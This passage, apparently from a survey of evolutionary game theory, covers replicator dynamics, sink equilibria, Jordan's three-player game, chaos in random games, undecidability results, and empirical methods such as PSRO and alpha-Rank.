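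The condition also explains the result for zero-sum games. In any 2 × 2 square of such a game, the gains from leaving one corner add up to the negative of the sum for the opposite corner. The missing outcome lies outside the sink equilibrium, so both arrows lead away from it and its sum is positive. The sum at the opposite corner, w, is therefore negative, and the game is pseudoconvex.

Failing the test is inconclusive when one of the two gains is negative, because the missing outcome may spread near w but then shrink by more as play continues around the cycle.

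### Cycles of outcomes

If the gains along a cycle of six or more outcomes differ, they must increase somewhere, so the gain from leaving some outcome exceeds the gain from arriving at it, and the cycle fails the pseudoconvexity test. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) prove that such a cycle is still an attractor if it is a sink equilibrium, whatever the payoffs and the number of players. For a cycle of four outcomes, the attractor is the whole 2 × 2 face, where the populations follow closed loops as in Matching Pennies.

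The proof uses best-response learning, in which each player keeps a running total of what every strategy would have earned and plays the one with the largest total. While play stays at one outcome, the totals change at constant rates, so a matrix maps the totals at the start of the stay to those at the end. Multiplying the matrices for all the stays gives a single matrix for a full circuit of the cycle. The cycle is stable if this matrix has a real eigenvalue that is above 1 and larger in absolute value than all the others, and if that eigenvalue's eigenvector corresponds to stays of positive length at each outcome in the right order.

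In the first version of Shapley's game, this eigenvalue is about 9.9, so each circuit lasts about 9.9 times as long as the one before. In the version without ties, the length of each long stay is twice that of the previous stay plus the lengths of the two stays before that, and the eigenvalue is about 273. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a cycle is stable under best-response learning exactly when it is stable under the replicator equations, so one test works for both. The test's computing time grows polynomially with the length of the cycle and the size of the game.

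A cycle can pass the test even if arrows lead out of it. Such a cycle attracts a positive volume of interior starting states, but it isn't an attractor because some nearby boundary states leave it. A list of sink equilibria can therefore miss lasting patterns of play. The test also only checks a given cycle, and whether an efficient method can find all of a game's stable cycles is an open question.

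### Other learning rules and more players

Abbadi and colleagues show that one direction of these results holds for all follow-the-regularized-leader rules. If a set of states is Lyapunov stable under such a rule, no strictly profitable switch leads from a pure outcome in the set to one outside it. Finding such a switch therefore shows that a proposed set is not stable under any of these rules.

The other direction fails in a game with three players who have two strategies each. The outcomes are the corners of a cube, and the only sink equilibrium contains seven of them, so its content is the three faces that don't touch the missing corner. On the top face, the third player would lose by switching strategies at the corner directly above the missing one. But when the other two players put about equal weight on each of their strategies, the third player's gains from switching at the other corners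 outweigh that loss. The third player then moves toward the bottom face, the missing outcome starts to occur, and trajectories that began close to the three faces leave them.

No pure outcome in this game is a local source, but the centre of the top face is a mixed local source. It is still an open question whether every sink equilibrium whose content does not attract must contain a local source, pure or mixed.

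Abbadi and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for any number of players. For each outcome β inside the set and each outcome α outside it, they add up the gains each player would get by switching alone from β to their strategy in α. If the sum is negative for every such pair, the set's content is an attractor under the replicator equations and under related rules that keep all shares above zero. For the replicator equations, sums of zero are also allowed if no arrow leaves the set.

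For two players, this condition is stricter than pseudoconvexity, which checks only the pairs in squares with one missing outcome. Abbadi and colleagues give an example of a face that attracts nearby states but fails their condition. One player loses 3 by switching to a strategy outside the face, while the other gains 5 by switching within it, so their payoff changes sum to 2. The outcome of both switches spreads for a while because the second player's new strategy becomes more common, even though the first player's is dying out.

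### Which sink equilibrium will the populations reach?

When a game has several sink equilibria, the arrows alone do not determine how often play reaches each one. *Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) models play as a random walk along the arrows, where the probability of each move is proportional to the switching player's gain. The paper derives this walk from a noisy version of the replicator dynamics, in the limit where the noise is small and play is close to a pure outcome. Moves across ties have infinitesimal probability, so play crosses a tie only when no profitable switch leads onwards. To handle this, the paper's algorithm merges any group of outcomes whose only exits are ties into a single point, and repeats until no such group remains.

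The algorithm computes the exact probability of reaching each sink equilibrium from a pure starting outcome, whether fixed or drawn at random from any distribution. Its running time grows at most as the number of arrows to the power 4/3. For mixed starting states, Hakim and colleagues estimate the probabilities by simulating many runs.

In the coordination game with the curved separatrix, where A = diag(4, 1) and B = diag(1, 1), the row player gains 4 by leaving (2, 1) and the column player gains 1, so the walk goes from there to the first equilibrium, (1, 1), with probability 4/5. From (1, 2), both gains are 1, so the walk goes to (1, 1) with probability 1/2. If all four outcomes are equally likely at the start, the walk ends at (1, 1) with probability 0.575, while the basin of (1, 1) under the replicator equations covers 0.760 of the square.

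The starting distribution explains part of the difference, but the walk also differs from the noise-free flow near the same corners. Suppose a few members of each population deviate from (2, 1), and all small shares of deviants are equally likely. Nearly all of these states lead to the first equilibrium, because the row deviants multiply four times as fast as the column deviants. Near (1, 2), about 84 per cent of such states lead to it. Biggar and Shames say in their survey of preference graphs that nobody yet knows whether probabilities proportional to the gains are the right choice for approximating other dynamics.

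Because the conjecture is false, the walk can also make a sink equilibrium look permanent when it isn't. A walk that enters a sink equilibrium never leaves it, but in the game with two sink equilibria and one attractor, small disturbances can carry the populations from one sink equilibrium to the other.

### What the arrows leave out

All 2 × 2 coordination games have the same preference graph, up to the names of the strategies. This graph determines the number of attractors but not the size of their basins, which can range from almost none to almost all of the unit square.

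The graph doesn't determine speeds either. Suppose that in Shapley's game without ties, each player's payoff at the three outcomes off the cycle is 0.99 instead of 0. Every arrow keeps its direction, but each circuit now lasts about 10 times as long as the previous one, instead of 273 times as long.

The graph also does not determine what happens inside an attractor. In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs for ties, every outcome can reach every other, so the attractor is the whole state space whether play is regular, is chaotic or approaches the boundary. Abbadi and colleagues show four games that have the same graph and differ in a single payoff, but whose trajectories converge to different faces.

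## What happens with many strategies or more than two players?

The preference graph works the same way for three players as for two, since each arrow still represents one player's gain from switching alone. The replicator equations change more, because a strategy's payoff now depends on the combination of strategies the opponents play.

### The equations for N populations

Suppose three populations have shares x, y and z, and a member of the first earns a_ijk by using strategy i against opponents who use j and k. Strategy i then earns on average

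π_i = Σ a_ijk y_j z_k, summed over all j and k.

The equation still has the form dx_i/dt = x_i(π_i − π̄), where π̄ is the average payoff in the first population. With N populations, each term of π_i contains a product of N − 1 shares, one from each of the other populations.

A population with k strategies still adds k − 1 dimensions to the state space, but the payoff table grows much faster. If each of N players has k strategies, there are k^N pure outcomes with N payoffs each, for a total of N·k^N payoffs. A two-player game with five strategies per player has 50 payoffs and an eight-dimensional state space. With six players, it has 93,750 payoffs and 24 dimensions.

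Much of the two-population theory still holds because π_i does not depend on x. The flow therefore preserves volume in log-ratio coordinates, and no interior state can attract all nearby states. As a result, the attracting rest points are exactly the strict Nash equilibria, as Abbadi and colleagues state for any number of players. Strictly dominated strategies still die out, and every attractor still contains a sink equilibrium.

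A game with two strategies per player has at most two attractors when there are two players, but it can have more when there are three. Suppose three players each choose 0 or 1, and everyone earns 1 if the sum is even and 0 if it is odd. Four outcomes have an even sum, and a player who switches alone from any of them earns 0 instead of 1, so this game has four attractors.

Mixed equilibria also become harder to find. With two players, the conditions that make players indifferent are linear. In a game with three players and two strategies each, these conditions contain products of shares. Eliminating two of the shares leaves a quadratic equation in the third. Such a game can have two separate interior equilibria, and their shares can be irrational even if every payoff is a whole number.

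The theorem about time averages depended on the same linearity. The time average of y_j z_k generally differs from the product of the two separate averages, so the time average of a trajectory that stays away from the boundary need not be an equilibrium. It is one if each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from separate two-player games.

With more than two players, the zero-sum property also no longer guarantees a conserved quantity. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a third player who has only one strategy and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. The first two players' shares move exactly as they did in the original game, which need not have a conserved quantity. The quantity is still conserved in the zero-sum network games mentioned earlier.

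### Jordan's game

In 1993 James Jordan published a three-player game, with two strategies per player, that became the standard example of failed convergence in games with more than two players. The players sit in a circle and show heads or tails, and each wants to differ from the player before them. *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier* (Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues, 2011) studies a version with a parameter M of at least 1. Each player's payoffs are as follows.

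| | Previous player shows heads | Previous player shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 0 | 1 |
| **Tails** | M | 0 |

If x_1, x_2 and x_3 are the shares of heads, then

dx_1/dt = x_1(1 − x_1)[1 − (M + 1)x_3],

and x_2 responds to x_1, and x_3 to x_2, in the same way. No pure equilibrium exists, because three players in a circle cannot all differ from their predecessors. The only equilibrium has a share 1/(M + 1) of heads in every population, and each player expects M/(M + 1).

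With c = M/(M + 1), the eigenvalues there are −c and c/2 ± 0.87c·i. They sum to zero, as volume preservation requires, but they do not come in pairs of opposite sign as they would with two populations. Populations that start with exactly equal shares converge to the equilibrium, while other small deviations spiral outwards.

The spiral leads to a cycle through six outcomes, here written in the order of the players:

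THT → HHT → HTT → HTH → TTH → THH → THT.

At each of these outcomes, one player matches the predecessor and can gain by switching, and the gain alternates between 1 and M. One player earns M, another earns 1 and the third earns nothing, so the payoffs add up to M + 1. At the equilibrium they add up to 3M/(M + 1), which is below 3 for every M. With M = 9, the total payoff is 10 on the cycle and 2.7 at the equilibrium.

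Kleinberg and colleagues proved that for M of at least 7, every interior trajectory that does not start with three equal shares converges to the cycle. In their proof, the total payoff rises while it is at or below its equilibrium level. Once it is above that level, the product of x_i^M(1 − x_i) over the three players falls towards zero, which drives the populations to the boundary. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer had already proved convergence for M = 1. For every other M, Biggar and Papadimitriou's theorem on cycles that are sink equilibria shows that the cycle attracts nearby states, but the theorem does not cover all interior starts.

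As in Shapley's game, the populations stay near each outcome for longer and longer. When M = 1, each long stay lasts about as long as the previous two combined, so the lengths grow like Fibonacci numbers and each circuit takes about 18 times as long as the one before. When M = 9, each circuit takes about 1,000 times as long as the one before.

No player does worse in the long run than at the equilibrium. If the previous player has shown heads a fraction z of the time, always showing heads would have earned 1 − z on average and always showing tails Mz. The larger of these is at least M/(M + 1), the equilibrium payoff. Under replicator dynamics, a player's total earnings never fall more than a fixed amount below those of the best single strategy in hindsight, so any shortfall in the player's average shrinks to zero over time. Czechowski and Piliouras study other games where everyone has two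 strategies and each player's payoff depends on only one other player. They give conditions under which the sum of the players' payoffs, averaged over time, is at least the sum at a Nash equilibrium.

### Randomly drawn games

Individual examples cannot show how common such behaviour is, so several studies draw the payoffs at random. *Two-population replicator dynamics and number of Nash equilibria in random matrix games* (Galla, 2006) and *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) consider two players with many strategies. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) considers more players, and *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, 2017) compares learning rules.

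| Study | Players | Strategies per player in the main simulations | Learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galla | 2 | 500 | Replicator equations with a penalty on common strategies |
| Galla and Farmer | 2 | 50 | Exponential weights with fading memory |
| Sanders and colleagues | 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 50, 12, 6 and 4 respectively | Exponential weights with fading memory |
| Pangallo and colleagues | 2 | 20 | Six rules, including two-population replicator dynamics |

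All four draw payoffs from a normal distribution and vary Γ, which measures how closely the players' payoffs at the same outcome are related. At Γ = −1 the game is zero-sum, and at Γ = 0 the payoffs are unrelated. With two players, both always earn the same at Γ = 1.

Galla's penalty lowers a strategy's payoff by 2u times its own share, with the shares scaled so that they average 1. The payoff then depends on the strategy's own population, so play can converge to a mixture. For very large games, Galla calculates that a single stable mixture exists only if u exceeds (1 + Γ)/(2√2). This threshold is 0.71 for identical payoffs (Γ = 1), 0.35 for unrelated ones (Γ = 0) and zero for zero-sum games (Γ = −1). Below it, the number of Nash equilibria grows exponentially with the number of strategies. Play still settles if the players have identical payoffs, though the final state depends on where they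 start. In other games it keeps fluctuating. The ordinary replicator equations have u = 0, which is below the threshold in every large random game that isn't zero-sum.

In continuous time, exponential weights with fading memory give the earlier equations with exploration. The exploration parameter T equals α/β, where α is the fraction of the payoff totals lost at each step and β is how strongly choices respond to those totals. With α = 0, the rule gives the replicator equations. Galla and Farmer found that play settled when the players' payoffs were strongly opposed and memory was short. When payoffs were unrelated and memory was long, play followed closed loops or chaotic attractors in a 98-dimensional state space. Some strategies fell to probabilities as low as 10^−72 between bursts of heavy use.

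These chaotic attractors need some fading of memory, because without it the flow preserves volume and has no interior attractor. When Pangallo and colleagues simulated the replicator equations without fading, one strategy after another took over at intervals that grew exponentially, much as in Shapley's and Jordan's games.

More players make convergence harder. For p players with unrelated payoffs and very many strategies, Sanders and colleagues calculate that play reaches a single stable state only if T exceeds √(e(p − 1)), where e is about 2.718. Payoffs are scaled so that the earnings of a player's strategies against evenly mixed opponents have a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 1.65 for two players, 2.33 for three and 4.95 for ten, though one of the paper's captions reverses the direction of this shift. In two-player zero-sum games any amount of fading stabilises play, but with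 three or more players chaos persists until T is large enough.

The calculation matched simulations well for two players with 50 strategies. For five players with four strategies each, the unstable region was somewhat smaller than predicted. The size of the payoff table limits larger tests, since ten players with ten strategies each require 100 billion entries.

Pangallo and colleagues use a simpler predictor of non-convergence. Two players take turns, each choosing the best reply to the other's last move, until they reach either a pure equilibrium or a cycle of best replies. In a game with one equilibrium and one cycle that uses two strategies per player, the predicted rate of non-convergence is 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds. The researchers tested this formula on 1,000 random games with 20 strategies per player and 100 starting states each. The predictions correlated strongly with the results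 for all six learning rules. For the replicator equations, the predictions also had no systematic offset from the actual rate, since these equations cannot settle at a mixed equilibrium.

Best-reply cycles become common as games grow. When the two players' payoffs are unrelated, 12.5 per cent of 2 × 2 games have a cycle, compared with 84 per cent of 30 × 30 games. Of the 30 × 30 games, 36 per cent have a cycle but no pure equilibrium, 48 per cent have both, and 16 per cent have no cycle. Cycles are more common in competitive games, where the players' payoffs are negatively correlated. At a correlation of Γ = −0.7, only 2.7 per cent of 10 × 10 games have no cycle. Positive correlation makes cycles rarer.

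These percentages describe random payoff tables, but real games have structure. Coordination and potential games, for example, never have best-reply cycles, yet they make up a tiny fraction of large random games. Pangallo and colleagues leave open whether the conflicts people face resemble typical random games. Galla and Farmer note that learning parameters fitted to laboratory data lie near or inside the chaotic region, but most of those experiments used games with few strategies.

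### Why no general theory can cover every game

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) prove in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* that the one-population replicator equation, with a suitable payoff matrix, can approximate essentially any smooth dynamical system as closely as desired. Part of the construction applies to systems in which each variable's growth rate is a sum of products of powers of the variables. If each product is treated as a new variable, its growth rate is linear in the products, and a system with linear growth rates can be rewritten as a replicator equation with one extra strategy. Their example reproduces the Lorenz system, the textbook case of chaos.

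Two populations that play a symmetric game and start with identical strategy shares follow the one-population equation. An attractor in the interior of the one-population state space cannot attract all nearby states of the two-population flow, because that flow preserves volume. If the flow contracts towards the attractor while the populations stay identical, it must expand in some direction in which they differ. This happens in the two-population Hawk–Dove game.

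*No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (2022) shows that replicator dynamics in matrix games can simulate a universal Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer. No program can decide in general whether a Turing machine will halt, so no program can decide, for every game and starting state, whether play will reach a given region.

Changing the learning rule does not remove every obstacle. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) constructs a game whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop in a four-dimensional state space. Suppose a continuous rule led play from every state to this loop, and small disturbances could not keep play elsewhere. The rule would then carry the whole state space into a thin ring around the loop. The state space has no hole, so a rubber band stretched around the loop can shrink to a point within it. The rule would carry every stage of that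 shrinking into the ring, so the band would also shrink to a point inside the ring, which is impossible. Therefore, no continuous rule can lead play to the loop in this way from every state. The result holds in continuous and discrete time.

### Payoff tables estimated by simulation

Some games, such as poker, auctions or contests between trained AI agents, are too complicated to write down. To analyse them, researchers can choose a few complete strategies, simulate the combinations, average the payoffs and treat the resulting table as a small game. Wellman and colleagues call this *empirical game-theoretic analysis*. They trace the explicit use of both equilibrium and evolutionary methods on such tables to a 2002 paper by William Walsh and co-workers. Later researchers ran replicator dynamics on tables for poker and double auctions.

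Wellman and colleagues illustrate the method with three bidders in a series of three auctions. Each bidder offers a fixed fraction, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, of what the next item would add to the value of their winnings. The bidders are interchangeable, so only the number using each fraction matters. This leaves ten distinct combinations instead of 27, and the researchers simulated each one 10,000 times.

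If equal shares of a population offer 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, they earn about 38.8, 37.2 and 25.5 respectively, so the bidders who offer 0.7 soon die out. When everyone else offers 0.5, a bidder earns 36.9 by offering 0.3 and 36.8 by offering 0.5. This difference of 0.1 is between two noisy averages, and if the true difference had the opposite sign, offering 0.5 would be a second strict equilibrium with its own basin of attraction.

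A payoff table that records only how many players use each strategy gives the wrong dynamics when the players have different roles. In Matching Pennies, averaging over the two roles puts a zero in every cell, because one player wins what the other loses. The replicator equation built from this table predicts no motion, but the two populations actually circle forever.

Counting strategies separately for each role avoids this error, as in the two-player tables described earlier, but makes the table larger. For six players with five strategies, a fully symmetric table has 210 rows. A table with separate counts for three buyers and three sellers has 1,225, and one that treats all six players as different has 15,625. In the buyer–seller version, buyers also meet other buyers, so mixed equilibria can attract nearby states.

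Some questions can be answered with only a small part of the table. With six distinct players, checking whether a pure outcome is a strict equilibrium, and therefore an attractor, requires simulating that outcome and the 24 others that can be reached when one player switches strategy. Missing entries can also be estimated from known ones, but the estimates can be inaccurate. In the auction example, interpolation gave a payoff of 47.85 for offering 0.4 against two bidders who offer 0.3, while direct simulation gave 50.48. In 2025 Shao and co-workers proposed estimating missing entries in a way that cautiously favours equilibria well supported by the available data.

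Many current projects also generate the strategies automatically. In policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the computer solves the current payoff table, trains a new agent against that solution, adds the agent to the table and repeats. Abbadi and colleagues (2026) warn that when designers turn a ranking of outcomes into numerical rewards, the ranking alone need not determine how learning agents behave in the long run.

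### α-Rank

α-Rank, introduced in 2019, ranks strategies without solving for Nash equilibria and without requiring the players to have the same role. It imagines a population for each player, with everyone in it using the same strategy. Occasionally a newcomer tries another strategy, which either dies out or takes over that population. The chance of a takeover rises with the payoff gain, and the parameter α sets how strongly. The method scores each outcome by the share of time that this random process spends there in the long run. With six players and five strategies, the process has 15,625 outcomes and 24 possible switches from each.

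When α is large, profitable switches dominate, so the process follows the arrows of the preference graph and spends nearly all its time in sink equilibria. Biggar and Papadimitriou explain that α-Rank uses these sets to approximate attractors. The approximation has the problems described earlier, and more players can make them worse. With three players, a single 2 × 2 × 2 part of a larger game can connect two sink equilibria, without the chain of saddles that two-player games require.

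The ranking can also differ from how long replicator dynamics spend near each outcome. In Jordan's game, a large α gives each of the six outcomes on the cycle a weight of one sixth for any M, so heads and tails tie. Under the replicator equations with M = 9, however, the populations eventually spend between 90 and 99 per cent of the time near outcomes in which only one player shows heads.
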